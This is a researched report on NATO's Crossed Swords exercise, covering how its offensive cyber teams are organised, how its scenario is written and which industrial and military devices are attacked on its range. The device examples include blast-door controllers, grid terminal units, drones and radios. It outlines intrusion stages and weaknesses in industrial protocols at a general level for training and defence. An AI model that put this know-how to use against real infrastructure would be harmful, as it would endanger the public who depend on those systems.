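# Crossed Swords: how NATO nations train offensive cyber teams on a range, and what that offers tests of AI agents

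## What is Crossed Swords, and why does it train attackers?

Crossed Swords is a yearly exercise in which cyber specialists from NATO countries and their partners practise attacking computer networks. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, Estonia, organises it. In 2019 and early 2020 it ran the exercise jointly with CERT.LV, Latvia's national response team for computer security incidents. Crossed Swords trains the attackers, whereas most cyber exercises train defenders and use attackers to give them something to respond to.

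*Crossed Swords*, by Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, gives the fullest public description of the exercise, as it stood in 2019. They say the exercise began in 2014, and they knew of no earlier research paper on how to design an exercise for attackers. According to CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords Reached New Levels of Multinational and Interdisciplinary Cooperation*, Blumbergs founded the exercise and Ottis headed exercise control in early 2020. Because insiders wrote it, the paper is a good guide to what the organisers built but a weaker one to how well it works.

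Trainees attempt an end-to-end intrusion, an attack that runs from first access to the final objective, rather than a single task such as guessing a password. End-to-end intrusions also matter in testing AI agents, which are language models connected to tools (such as a command line) that take a series of actions towards a goal. To find out whether an agent could manage a whole intrusion, testers need a realistic network that they can safely let it attack, and some idea of how far skilled people get on one. Crossed Swords has had skilled people attack such networks for years.

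### The range and the coloured teams

A cyber range is an isolated network of virtual and physical machines for practising or testing attack and defence. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software, and one physical server can run many of them. Because a range is separate from working systems, attackers can use real techniques and break things there.

The 2019 Crossed Swords range had around 200 virtual machines. They formed a simulated internet, a segment for the attackers to work from, and target networks with ordinary Windows and Linux office computers. Some equipment can't be adequately simulated in software, so the organisers also connected physical devices, including industrial controllers, to the same network.

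Tallinn has a building for this kind of work, Cyber Range 14. The U.S. Department of War's *Sword 26* (2026) describes a week there in May 2026, when Estonian soldiers tried to get into simulated power and rail networks from several places in the city while American soldiers searched the networks for them. The Estonians were the red team, the usual name for the attackers, and the Americans were the blue team, or defenders.

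Crossed Swords keeps the usual red and blue team names but changes some of the teams' work. In 2019 the training audience was the red team, which had around fifty people. The blue team had at most four members, all experienced attackers who answered to the organisers. They played the target's ordinary employees, reading the red team's messages and deciding from the quality of the lure whether to open the attachment and let the attackers in. They also played the adversary, and in both roles they could control how far the red team advanced.

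The white team controls the scenario and may give a hint to a group that is wasting time on a decoy. The yellow team monitors the network and shows the red team, in near real time, what a defender could detect. The green team builds the machines and keeps them running.

So the 2019 red team faced monitors, decoys and a few role-players, but no full team of defenders training to beat it. Later editions have moved some way from this. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the director and deputy director of the 2025 edition, lists two cyber headquarters among the exercise's elements, along with threat hunters (analysts who search a network for intruders already inside it) and incident responders. Nobody has published a description of the newer format as detailed as the one for 2019.

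### The other exercise, Locked Shields

Locked Shields, the CCDCOE's larger exercise, follows the standard format, in which a red team attacks and many blue teams defend. It dates from 2010, according to the CCDCOE, and had more than 3,000 participants from 38 nations in 2023, according to the CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defense exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2023). Arik, Venables and Ottis studied the 2022 editions of Locked Shields and Crossed Swords in *The Optimal Organisational Structure for Cyber Operations based on Exercise Lessons*. They explain that the Locked Shields score counts the attacks a blue team fended off and the availability of the systems it defended, and also covers forensics and law.

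Cowan (2019), in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise*, reports from the CCDCOE that Crossed Swords came before Locked Shields in the calendar and trained the specialists who would form the Locked Shields red team, which plays the attackers. The two red teams were organised similarly. The Crossed Swords red team of 2019 had sub-teams for network attacks, web applications and client-side attacks, which go through a user rather than a server. The Locked Shields red team of 2022 also had sub-teams for these specialities.

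Locked Shields blue teams often arrive as established teams, with their own command structure and procedures. The nine national teams that Arik and colleagues examined averaged 80 people, more than the whole Crossed Swords red team of 2019. Most Crossed Swords trainees arrive as individuals who have not trained together, and Arik and colleagues point out that a group put together for a few days cannot go through the stages by which strangers become a working team. However, Crossed Swords gives its headquarters staff room to try out procedures in a changing scenario, while Locked Shields has fixed rules to protect the technical integrity of its network. Blumbergs and colleagues say the small size of Crossed Swords also let them bring in prototypes and unorthodox equipment.

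The contrast between defence and offence has weakened in the past few years, but it still holds. The security company mnemonic, which first took part in 2025, describes Crossed Swords as focusing mainly on offensive activity, but also including defensive operations and work in the information space.

### Attackers for a defensive alliance

Blumbergs and colleagues give a defensive reason for training attackers. Defence and attack depend on each other in real operations, so an alliance that wants better defences has to exercise both. The range also helps participants who have industrial control equipment in their own organisations but are not allowed to attack it because it is in use. On the range, they can find out how weak such equipment is.

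Training a red team for Locked Shields explains much of the design of Crossed Swords, but not all of it. A team whose only job was to harass the defenders there would have little use for a cyber headquarters, special forces or legal advisers at every level of command. These suit an exercise in how a state conducts an operation. The organisers called the 2019 operation responsive cyber defence, which means entering an attacker's systems to trace or stop an attack already under way. The trainees act for Berylia, a small fictional NATO member that its larger neighbour Crimsonia has attacked.

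How far this counts as defence depends partly on labels, which have varied. In December 2024 the CCDCOE announced an "offensive cyber operations exercise", but its November 2025 headline omitted the word "offensive". That year Dall and Hladky defined Crossed Swords as a comprehensive cyber defence exercise, though its participants included offensive cyber units. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) carried a blunter statement from the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, who called for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities".

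The CCDCOE, in Tallinn, is one of NATO's Centres of Excellence, which nations sponsor and staff and NATO accredits. These centres are outside the NATO command structure, so Saar does not speak for NATO's commanders. Every ally sponsors the CCDCOE, and eight partner nations also contributed as of *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023), from NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future capabilities. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, counted experts from 39 nations at the CCDCOE by 2026. The CCDCOE's work is research, training, exercises and doctrine. It is also the home of the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

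In 2019 NATO said that it is a defensive alliance with "no plans to develop its offensive cyber capabilities", a statement that Arik and colleagues quote as official policy. They conclude that it relies on its member states for these capabilities, through an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). When a NATO commander requests a cyber effect on a target, allies may offer to provide it, case by case, but none has to. The ally that provides it plans and carries out the operation under its own national command, so NATO gets the effect without taking charge of the people or tools that produced it.

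Under such an arrangement, national teams must have the skill themselves, and Crossed Swords trains those teams. Allied Command Transformation described the series in 2023 as exclusively for national red teamers and cyber command specialists, and Dall and Hladky list support for national capability development as the centre's strategic focus. The exercise may also appeal to countries because they rarely disclose much about their cyber forces, and an unclassified scenario set among invented islands lets them work together without revealing their own plans. This is an inference, and none of the organisers says so.

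SCEPVA was still NATO's framework in May 2026, according to C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), a short paper from the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *RFI-ACT-SACT-26-26-Cyberspace Warfare Development and Experimentation Campaign* (2026) collects answers to questions that companies asked in March about a planned round of cyber experiments. One company asked for NATO's policy or doctrine on offensive cyber operations, and the command pointed to NATO's published doctrine for cyberspace operations and its public material on cyber defence. Another asked how allied operations might collide under SCEPVA, and the command replied that such details were classified above the level of the exchange. There is no public sign of a new policy, though one could exist and be classified.

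National policies have shifted more visibly. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, cites the Dutch defence cyber strategy of October 2025, which commits the Netherlands to disabling hacker groups before they strike and says that the country is already inside some groups' systems. Another CEPA analysis criticises the alliance as passive and too dependent on a few states: most allies concentrate on protecting networks, and only a few, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, have military forces for offensive cyber operations. C2COE defends SCEPVA as a way to work with cyber capabilities that belong to sovereign states. The two positions are partly compatible, since an arrangement can suit sovereign states even if most of them have nothing to contribute. Crossed Swords addresses that gap by training specialists from some forty countries, though their governments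 decide how to use the training.

### From workshop to headquarters exercise

Crossed Swords began as a fairly simple technical workshop for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. By 2019 the red team had a "kinetic" sub-team, kinetic being the military word for physical force. Its members came from the armed forces and the police, and their tasks included getting into premises and bringing out hardware for the forensic analysts to examine. The 2019 edition was also the first with a Cyber Command element, in which officers practise directing the whole operation.

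In early 2020, six nations jointly staffed that command element in Riga, and the action ran in several places at once. Travel restrictions forced that year's second edition online. The CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely* (2020) counts 74 technical experts and members of cyber commands from 20 countries, and nearly 120 participants including military police and special operators. It also reports that the trainees divided evenly between technical teams and command, so the exercise was much more than a workshop for penetration testers. Arik, the lead author of the comparison with Locked Shields, commanded the cyber headquarters in that edition, so his paper is also partly an insider's account.

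By 2023 the exercise aimed for a complete sequence of attacks with digital forensics built in. In 2025 private companies joined the planning phase for the first time, and the two headquarters each represented a fictional country. The Estonian Cyber Command led one and NATO's own cyber operations and cyber security centres led the other, so NATO staff now practise on this range too. Kovacs (2026) confirms in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the 2026 edition opened in Tallinn in the first week of November. OpenAI, which supplied the tools, reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that this edition added a training stream in which participants built AI agents. The only headcount for the 2026 edition comes from a personal newsletter, Teige's *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (2026), and needs confirmation.

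| Edition | People | Countries | Size of range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | over 100 | 21 | about 200 virtual machines | Cowan; Blumbergs and colleagues |
| Early 2020, Riga | over 120 | 26 | no figure | CERT.LV |
| Late 2020, remote | nearly 120 | 20 | over 300 virtual machines | CCDCOE |
| 2023 | no figure | over 20 | 400 systems | NATO Allied Command Transformation |
| November 2025 | about 240 | about 40 | no figure | Dall and Hladky |
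| November 2026 | reportedly over 250 | reportedly over 40 | no figure | Teige |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some counts include everyone in the building and others may not, and a "system" in 2023 may not be a virtual machine. Attendance still roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, but the 2025 edition had fewer than a tenth as many people as Locked Shields in 2023.

Hoover (2026), in *Maryland Guard Participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian Partners*, gives the same 240 participants for 2025 but about 45 countries. The directors' figure of 40 is the better one to use, because Hoover wrote for one of the visiting units three months after the event, and Estonian World's report from the opening also gives around 40.

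The number of editions is unclear. A yearly exercise that started in 2014 would have reached its seventh edition in early 2020, but CERT.LV calls that one the sixth, and the CCDCOE calls the remote edition later that year the seventh. Either the organisers skipped a year or they don't count the first workshop, and neither body explains which. There has been one edition each year since, so the November 2026 edition was the thirteenth by the organisers' numbering, or the fourteenth if the first workshop counts and no year was skipped.

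## How does a red team run an operation in the exercise?

The 2019 exercise simulated a 24-hour operation over three consecutive days. About fifty trainees had to clear an intruder out of their fictional country's networks, trace the attack to its source and prevent a larger one. Blumbergs's doctoral thesis, *Specialized Cyber Red Team Responsive Computer Network Operations* (2019), gives the most detailed account of how the organisers wanted them to do this. He calls the 2019 edition "upcoming" when he introduces its chain of command, so that part of the thesis is a plan. The conference paper he and colleagues presented later that year keeps the plan almost unchanged.

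### Training objectives and mission objectives

The organisers set six training objectives, the things the red team should practise or learn:

1. Find out whether someone has broken into the systems the team defends, gather evidence of where the attack came from, and stop it.
2. Carry out responsive cyber defence by getting into the adversary's own systems.
3. Attack stealthily, and learn which techniques suit a fast covert operation.
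4. Work as one team towards the mission.
5. Develop the skills needed to manage an operation, pass on information and take over target systems.
6. Explore how cyber and kinetic operations depend on each other.

Cebul (2018) reported similar aims for the previous edition, in which trainees were to attribute attacks, launch stealthy counterattacks and coordinate cyber and kinetic units.

Half of the list concerns cooperation or management, partly because several groups attack the same networks at once. They can disrupt each other's attacks, which Blumbergs calls "friendly-fire", or repeat work another group has already done.

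The red team also has two mission objectives within the story. It must keep the defended systems running and remove the adversary from them. It must also use cyber and physical means together to deter or destroy a larger incoming attack. A red team can fail its mission and still get the training. In the editions before 2019, the red team completed the whole mission only once.

### The chain of command

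According to Blumbergs, no country had published how it commands an operation that combines hacking with physical force, so the organisers had to experiment. They wanted the command structure to be as simple as possible.

A cyber commander leads the red team. The organisers offer this post to the heads of national cyber commands, and whoever takes it is also a trainee. The commander practises keeping an overview of the operation while deciding what effects it should have. An effect is the result wanted at a target, such as a loss of power at a military base. The technical people practise proposing courses of action and reporting to a senior officer in terms the officer can follow.

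The leader group under the commander consists of the overall red team leader, an operational security officer and an intelligence officer. Operational security means keeping the adversary from discovering the operation, the people behind it or the machines they work from. The group turns the commander's wishes into tasks for the sub-teams. Blumbergs places the group at the strategic level in the thesis and at the operational level in the paper, but its duties are the same in both. Every level has legal advisers.

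The rest of the red team consists of five sub-teams, each with its own leader.

| Sub-team | What it does | What it can give the others |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side attack | Gets in through users, by means of lures or infected web pages, then spreads through the office network | A first foothold, control of user accounts |
| Network attack and exploit development | Maps the network and attacks exposed services, radio and mobile networks, and industrial equipment | Control of servers and devices |
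| Web applications | Attacks websites and the databases behind them | Passwords, emails, source code, a way into the internal network |
| Forensics | Examines seized devices and copies of disks and memory | Documents, encryption keys, addresses of the adversary's control servers |
| Kinetic forces | Enters buildings, watches or captures people, seizes hardware | Equipment that no network reaches |

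The organisers divided the red team by speciality so that trainees would have work throughout the exercise. If they had divided it by phase, with separate groups for reconnaissance, breaking in and the final objective, the group that broke in would have been idle once it had done so. Over several editions, they found that a sub-team works best with six to ten people, because smaller ones lack the necessary skills and larger ones are hard to manage.

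In their study of the 2022 exercises, Arik and colleagues approve of this chain of command because it sets out the levels clearly. They also cite a military rule of thumb, from a former officer they interviewed, that a commander should have no more than seven direct subordinates. The red team leader, with five sub-teams, is within that limit, but the leader of a ten-person sub-team exceeds it. Their approval is not independent, since Ottis, one of the three authors, also supervised Blumbergs's thesis.

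### How the organisers write the scenario

The organisers begin with the technical scenario. A core group of developers decides which systems it wants attacked, how those systems depend on each other, and which routes, including alternative ones, lead to them. The group then writes the political story, which gives the trainees a reason to attack, intelligence about what has happened, clear objectives, and rules of engagement, which are the limits a command sets in advance on what its forces may attack and how.

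The story takes place on the Cyberbian islands, where each island is a country. Berylia is the smallest, with a modest army and an economy that relies mainly on making electronics. Crimsonia is the largest. It is rich in natural resources, heavily armed and belongs to no alliance. Revalia is small, self-sufficient and neutral. The trainees are a rapid response team that the Berylian government has assembled under military command.

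Relations between Berylia and Crimsonia get worse with each edition. Over the years Crimsonia has launched cyberattacks on Berylia's critical infrastructure, planted insiders and double agents, set up military blockades and invaded. Each level of conflict allows different technical and physical actions. Revalia is there to complicate the response. Crimsonia can route its attacks through Revalian systems, and the red team may then have to find another way or collect more evidence before it acts there.

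Blumbergs explains that the aggression has to be severe because, with a subtler story, the trainees would struggle to show that they needed to enter Crimsonia's networks. The rest of the game depends on their entering those networks. The organisers have therefore largely settled in advance that Berylia may respond, and the trainees have to work out how and against which systems.

### One operation from start to finish

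No public account describes a 2019 operation from start to finish. The plot of the 2018 edition is better known. Aare Reintam, who managed the centre's technical exercises, explains it stage by stage in CyberScoop's *The reason a recent international cyber-exercise was so unique*. According to Cebul, that edition had 80 participants from 15 countries. Its red team had only three attack groups (client-side, web and network), but the stages also fit the 2019 design.

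The organisers had built the network of a large military base in a fictional country, along with the networks of the phone and power companies the base relied on. The trainees found a logic bomb, malicious code that waits for a set moment to run. It was due to go off in less than 48 hours and would have brought down the country's defence system. The attackers had surprised the military and avoided its defences by coming in through the civilian companies.

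The trainees first had to find out how far the attack had spread and whether they could trace it. They then had to decide whether they could defuse the bomb inside friendly networks or had to act in the adversary's. Under the 2019 chain of command, the cyber commander would make that decision and state the desired effect, and the leader group would divide the work among the sub-teams.

The red team first has to get into the adversary's networks. The client-side sub-team can send an employee a convincing message with an infected attachment, the web sub-team can break into a public website, and the network sub-team can look for a weakly protected service. Whichever succeeds sets up a hidden channel back to the red team's own machines, which lets the team work from inside the network.

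Next, the red team moves through the networks. In 2018 the trainees followed the attackers' route backwards through one network after another, including those of the civilian companies, to find the machines that had launched the attack and the control system hidden behind them. In an office network, the team usually gains higher privileges on one computer, uses them to reach others, and finally takes over the Windows domain, the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. Throughout, the yellow team shows the red team what a defender would notice.

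The red team gathers evidence as it works. Passwords taken from a website can give access to the next system, and the memory of a captured machine may contain the address of the server that controls the adversary's malware. In 2018 the trainees also used drones to locate mobile phones and other targets.

The 2018 trail ended at a data centre in a neighbouring country. Reintam explained that if the trainees could not reach their goal through the network, people might have to fetch the servers for forensic analysis. The trainees sent their troops across the border and recovered the server.

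Blumbergs gives a similar example for the 2019 design, in which the hacking and the physical force depend on each other. The cyber sub-teams find signs of a server that holds the adversary's encryption keys but is not connected to any network. They ask for help from the kinetic sub-team, which has learned to recognise the right hardware, remove it and preserve the evidence on it. The data centre has a blast door, which the kinetic sub-team can force with explosives or the cyber sub-teams can open through the industrial equipment that controls it. The choice affects how long the kinetic sub-team has inside. Once the server is out, forensic analysts can search it for the keys. The operation's final effect may also be on a physical system, such as the power supply of an enemy base.

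### Where the organisers step in

The organisers can help the red team, slow it down or change its course at several points in such an operation.

The client-side sub-team sends a lure, and the blue team, made up of experienced attackers, decides whether to open it. These experts can reward a careful lure and reject a clumsy one, unlike a simulated user that always clicks. But they are also likely to be more suspicious than ordinary employees, and they answer to the white team, which may want the sub-team to get in so that the exercise can continue.

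As the adversary, the blue team looks for traces of the red team, tries to work out its goal and, if the white team permits, breaks into the machines from which the red team operates. It mostly exploits the red team's carelessness, such as default passwords on the attacking machines, revealing information in documents sent to the target, or a back door left unattended. The organisers don't always seem to have used the blue team in this way. One former participant complained in a survey that the blue team had taken no action.

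Decoys are another obstacle. The organisers place fake systems in the adversary's networks and plant clues that lead to them, to teach trainees to recognise decoys and to see that not every system is worth attacking. Each sub-team has a liaison who passes on the white team's hints if the group gets stuck on a decoy, and who may also step in if it strays too far from the scenario.

The cyber commander has a similar helper, the strategic adviser, who also belongs to the white team. The adviser's job includes exploring routes that the organisers had not planned. The white team accepts these, and sometimes encourages them, as long as the trainees can still reach the mission objectives. Instructors help with the most technical work, such as finding a flaw in an industrial device and writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control, because the trainees would otherwise run out of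 time. They give their hints as leading questions.

All this makes sense for training, since a sub-team that spends three days on a decoy learns little, but it makes the results harder to interpret. How far a red team got depended partly on its skill and partly on how many hints it received and how strict the people reading its emails were. Blumbergs and colleagues do not count the hints, and anyone using past results to measure what skilled people can do on a range would need that count.

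### Dependence and shortage of time

The organisers designed nearly all the technical challenges so that no sub-team could solve them alone. In the example of the server with the encryption keys, one sub-team finds out that the server exists, another can reach it and a third can read what is on it. If one specialist could complete the whole operation without help, they would have no reason to learn how to pass on information, and three of the six training objectives would lose much of their purpose. Blumbergs and colleagues say they also wanted to push participants out of their comfort zones.

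They also made the technical scenario too large to finish in three days, so the red team has to decide which targets matter most for the mission and how many people to put on each. This is the commander's main problem, and it would largely disappear if the team had time to attack everything. Incomplete results are therefore normal and don't by themselves mean that a team is weak.

Blumbergs surveyed all 100 people who had taken part since 2014, and 33 replied, 21 of them from military organisations. The answers date from September 2018, before the first edition with a Cyber Command element. Twenty-eight rated the realism of the operations high or very high, and 24 said the same of the complexity of the technical challenges. These ratings are probably too favourable, since two thirds of the participants did not answer and Blumbergs had created the exercise.

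In the comments, one respondent found the technical complexity well balanced and said that communication and coordination were harder. Another found the infrastructure realistic but the communication within the team much less so, because it is hard to put together a fully functional team. A third said that new findings every few minutes made it hard to keep track of what was going on. Another thought that compressing all the phases of an intrusion into so short a time made the exercise somewhat less realistic.

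### From one commander to two headquarters

The 2019 plan put a commander, three officers and a few advisers above the sub-teams. By December 2021 the cyber headquarters had a staff of 23, and coordination was still the main difficulty. For *Planning Cyberspace Operations*, Arik, Venables and Ottis sent the staff a questionnaire on the final day of that exercise, and 19 replied. Each described cyber operations differently. About two thirds said their role did not match their abilities, and fewer than half understood the environment they were operating in. Only just over half had the software they needed, and the mission was unclear to the staff.

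Uko Valtenberg, who commanded the headquarters that year, gave part of the explanation in an interview. He said that its structure was not clearly defined, that some roles, including cyber intelligence, were missing, and that it joined in the second phase of the operation, just before planning for the attack began. The staff had therefore missed the phase in which they would normally have learned the operation's purpose. Valtenberg and Arik were colleagues at a security company, but this casts less doubt on criticism of a headquarters Valtenberg himself had led than it would on praise.

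For *Enhancing Operational Planning and Situational Awareness for Cyberspace Operations*, Arik, Venables and colleagues interviewed six people who had worked in or around the headquarters in the 2021 edition. The headquarters' procedures came from infantry practice and were too slow for cyber operations. One officer said the planning process lacked integration and digital tools, so people lost time searching for information and the sections' briefings did not fit together.

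For 2022, the organisers added mentors to the headquarters, as questionnaire respondents had requested. The staff prepared a first version of their own standard procedures, and Arik built a prototype planning tool that showed friendly, enemy and third-party systems on one screen. The commander now directed defensive units as well as offensive ones.

In the 2022 case study, Arik and colleagues describe a headquarters assembled ad hoc from individual experts. The organisers had trouble filling the planning posts, partly because nobody has established which skills a cyber operations planner needs. The staff also relied on the military decision-making process, a step-by-step planning method designed for a predictable enemy who follows a doctrine. Arik proposed adding a more detailed intelligence procedure for cyberspace.

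The leader of the Locked Shields red team was stricter in the same study. He screened his people, held a two-day workshop beforehand and considered poor teamwork a known cause of failed missions. A lack of shared training probably does more harm in a headquarters than in a technical sub-team, because a headquarters mostly coordinates other people.

It is unclear how much the mentors and the new procedures helped. The 2022 study reports no second questionnaire, and its interviews about the headquarters took place before that year's exercise.

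For 2025, the edition with two headquarters, Dall and Hladky list some offensive cyber units under command and others made up of "volunteers". They say the exercise tested frameworks for cyber volunteers, under the label "IT-Army". The label recalls the IT Army of Ukraine, the volunteer hackers who organised after the Russian invasion of 2022. Volunteers do not fit into the 2019 chain of command, in which every sub-team takes orders from the leader group. A headquarters can ask them to attack a target or leave it alone, but it may have no way to make them comply.

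The role of private companies changed too. In 2018, companies including the Latvian phone operator LMT contributed technology and expertise to help set up the exercise. Some company employees also took part as attackers. One survey participant found this "weird", since NATO countries reserve the use of force for government personnel. In 2025, companies joined the planning through a new Critical Infrastructure Task Force. One of them, mnemonic, says it helped decision-makers understand, plan and conduct operations inside private infrastructure.

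Dall and Hladky do not say whether the two headquarters of 2025 fought each other or worked side by side. If they fought each other, that would be a bigger change to the design than including the volunteers or the companies, because each side's attackers would have faced an enemy with its own commander and plan. The red team of 2019 faced at most four role-players.

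## Which industrial and physical systems are attacked, and how real are they?

The 2019 red team had few human opponents, but many of the machines it attacked were real. Blumbergs and colleagues describe ten specialised targets from the series, and Blumbergs adds three in his thesis. Only three of the thirteen are industrial control systems (ICSs), the computers and devices that run physical processes. These are a bunker door, a power grid and a railway control station. The others include burglar alarms, drones and military radios.

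Both lists cover the whole series up to 2019, so any one edition may not have had all thirteen targets. GREYCORTEX (2019), a Czech network security company that took part in the January 2019 edition, reports that the exercise included industrial control, physical security, drones and maritime surveillance. Real unmanned ground vehicles were new that year.

### What separates an industrial target from an office network

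Attackers in an office network usually want information, and the computers there run familiar systems such as Windows. An industrial network gives attackers access to machinery. Its basic unit is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a short program, and switches motors, valves or locks accordingly. A remote terminal unit (RTU) does a similar job at a distant site such as an electrical substation, sending measurements to a control centre and carrying out its commands.

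These devices exchange messages in industrial protocols, which few hackers know. Engineers designed many of the protocols for networks that outsiders could not reach, so they left out authentication, the check that a message comes from someone entitled to send it. The basic version of IEC 60870-5-104, which European grid operators use to control substations, has no such check. Much of the difficulty in attacking such a device is reaching it and learning what its messages mean.

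Blumbergs says industrial systems were built mainly to be dependable and to fail safely, and that they share weaknesses in data handling and network design. They are also losing the isolation that once protected them, as plants adopt ordinary network technology, connect industrial systems to office systems and add wireless links.

Attacks on physical systems also have different consequences, because a company can restore deleted files from a backup but can't repair a derailed train that way.

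### The door, the power grid and the railway

In the story, the bunker door is the blast door of the adversary's data centre. It ran on a set of connected Siemens S7-1200 controllers, a small and common type of PLC. They communicated through PROFINET IO, a protocol that carries instructions between industrial controllers and the devices they direct. The trainees had to work out what the controllers' messages meant before they could open or close the door over the network.

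For the power grid, the organisers used an RTU from the Estonian company Martem, which used the IEC 60870-5-104 protocol. Blumbergs also mentions IEC 61850, a family of standards for communication within substations. The trainees again had to work out the protocol and then switch the supply off or on. According to Blumbergs, red teams used this target to cut power to the enemy's military base.

The railway control station also had an S7-1200, but it used Siemens's own protocol. The trainees had to take control of the station and stop or derail the train.

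The controllers were real products, but what they controlled is less clear. The grid and railway must have been models or simulations, because nobody would connect working ones to such a range. Blumbergs and colleagues don't say whether the controllers moved a physical door.

All three targets test whether people can understand an unfamiliar protocol and then cause a controlled effect, which is harder than causing a fault. Many attackers could make a controller stop working, but a team waiting outside a blast door needs the door to open when they are ready to go in.

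### Alarms, vehicles, ships and radios

The other ten targets are not strictly industrial, though most of them also have effects outside the computer. The third column of the table is partly inferred, because the organisers name equipment makers more often than they describe the equipment's surroundings.

| Target | Real equipment | Simulated or acted | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | Paradox alarm | The guarded premises | Understanding how the alarm's parts communicate |
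| Surveillance camera | A network camera | What it guarded | Finding a weakness in the camera's web interface |
| Aerial vehicles | Threod drones | Their hostile mission | Taking over the steering or the video |
| Ground vehicles | Milrem vehicles | Their role as enemy tanks | Taking full control, through the network protocol or the control workstation |
| Ship steering and tracking | No maker named | Probably the ship | Understanding maritime protocols and creating a false picture of traffic |
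| Military radio network | Harris radios | The enemy's messages | Recovering encryption keys |
| Mobile base stations | Stations from the Latvian operator LMT | The enemy agent | Interpreting intercepted text messages and locating their sender |
| 4G mobile network | Ericsson equipment | Not described | Gaining access and reaching connected devices |
| Wireless ground sensors | Defendec sensors | Enemy troop movements | Using the sensors to follow troops |
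| Anonymity network | I2P, which hides who is communicating | The adversary's control channel | Intercepting and changing hidden traffic |

Much of this equipment came from companies near the organisers. Martem, Threod, Milrem and Defendec are Estonian and LMT is Latvian, and Threod and Milrem were partners of the 2019 exercise. This gave the organisers access to current products and, presumably, to people who understood them. But the list partly reflects which companies were willing to help, so it is a poor guide to what a real adversary would own.

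The ground vehicles suit an exercise about command as well as hacking, because the red team could attack either the link to the vehicle or the computer used to drive it. These attacks need different specialists, so a leader had to decide which sub-team should try and what other work that sub-team should leave.

The LMT base stations were connected to the actual mobile network, so this part of the exercise was not fully isolated. Blumbergs also writes that the red team had to infiltrate the "real" I2P network, though he may mean that the organisers ran the real I2P software inside the range, which would be much easier to control.

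### Attaching physical devices to a virtual network

The roughly 200 virtual machines ran on servers with the VMware ESXi software. Virtual machines on such a server exchange data through software switches. An administrator can link one of these switches to a physical network port, and a controller connected to that port then appears to the red team as another address on the network. This is the usual method, but Blumbergs and colleagues say only that they connected physical systems through the range's infrastructure, so their setup may have differed in some details.

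Physical devices matter most when the task is to find a weakness. A real controller contains the manufacturer's code, including mistakes nobody has noticed. A software imitation reproduces only what its author knew about the device, so it may lack flaws that a trainee could find in the original.

But physical equipment is awkward for any test that has to run many times under the same conditions. An organiser can copy a virtual machine or return it to an earlier state within minutes, but cannot do this with a drone. If one group breaks the only alarm system, the others have to wait for someone to repair it.

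Real devices also let participants attack equipment that they have at work but may not test there, because a plant that supplies customers can't risk stopping a controller. The organisers list this as a benefit of the exercise, and the reason is plausible. The favourable ratings in Blumbergs's 2018 survey are weaker support for it, because they concern the realism and difficulty of the exercise as a whole.

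### The research behind the targets

Some of the targets came out of Blumbergs's own research. He and Vaarandi developed Bbuzz, a fuzzer for analysing protocols that have little or no public documentation. A fuzzer sends a system many altered messages and records how the system responds. Bbuzz can change a single bit, which helps with protocols whose fields are shorter than a byte (eight bits) or cross from one byte into the next. Many fuzzers change whole bytes and handle such fields badly.

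Blumbergs and Vaarandi tested an attack at Locked Shields in 2017 on Link-1, a military protocol that carries aircraft positions from radars to command centres. According to CCDCOE's *New Research on Red-Teaming Technical Capabilities and Cyber Defence Exercises*, the attackers were able to put false aircraft into an air command system. They identified the critical parts of the protocol in one day.

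This is good evidence that an obscure protocol gives limited protection, but it is one case, and the conditions favoured the attackers. They had written the tool and could study the radar system on the exercise network before play began. During play, they still had to get into the defenders' local network by other means. Link-1 is also not an industrial protocol, although trainees at Crossed Swords successfully used the approach against network services that the organisers had built.

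The industrial research is closer to the targets on the range. In *Remote Exploit Development for Cyber Red Team Computer Network Operations*, Blumbergs examined equipment and protocols widely used across Europe and found critical weaknesses in PROFINET IO, IEC 60870-5-104 and a Martem terminal unit. He used a reference system to develop attacks on them, confirmed the attacks in real red team operations involving operators of critical infrastructure, reported the weaknesses to those affected and proposed countermeasures. He then built the attacks into Locked Shields and Crossed Swords.

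The bunker door and the power grid are based on weaknesses that the founder of the exercise had found himself. This helps the training, because instructors know that each problem has a solution and can steer trainees towards it in three days. But success on these targets means less, because the trainees were rediscovering a known weakness with help, which is easier than looking for one that might not exist. The research and one of the attack tools came out in February 2019, so a participant who had read the research could also have started with much of the answer.

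Blumbergs later helped design a range solely for industrial targets. In *Industrial and Automation Control System Cyber Range Prototype for Offensive Capability Development*, Uljāns and Blumbergs argue that exercises for attackers are limited in scope and mostly not public, and that the field needs an open, well-documented range. Blumbergs knew Crossed Swords better than almost anyone, so his argument suggests that the exercise had not met that need.

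### Water, and the editions after 2019

The most realistic industrial target known from the series was a water treatment system in Singapore. Participants at the January 2020 edition in Riga attacked it from more than 9,000 kilometres away, according to iTrust (2020), a security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. iTrust sent engineers to Riga to support the participants, while another five in Singapore enabled the remote attacks. CERT.LV confirms that the edition included a water purification system and says it also included a specialised communication network.

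The system, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), is a small working plant with pumps, tanks and filters, which iTrust built for research with money from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. Attackers can damage it in ways that reloading software would not fix. Engineers had to be available at both ends of the connection, which gives some idea of the staff a realistic physical target needs.

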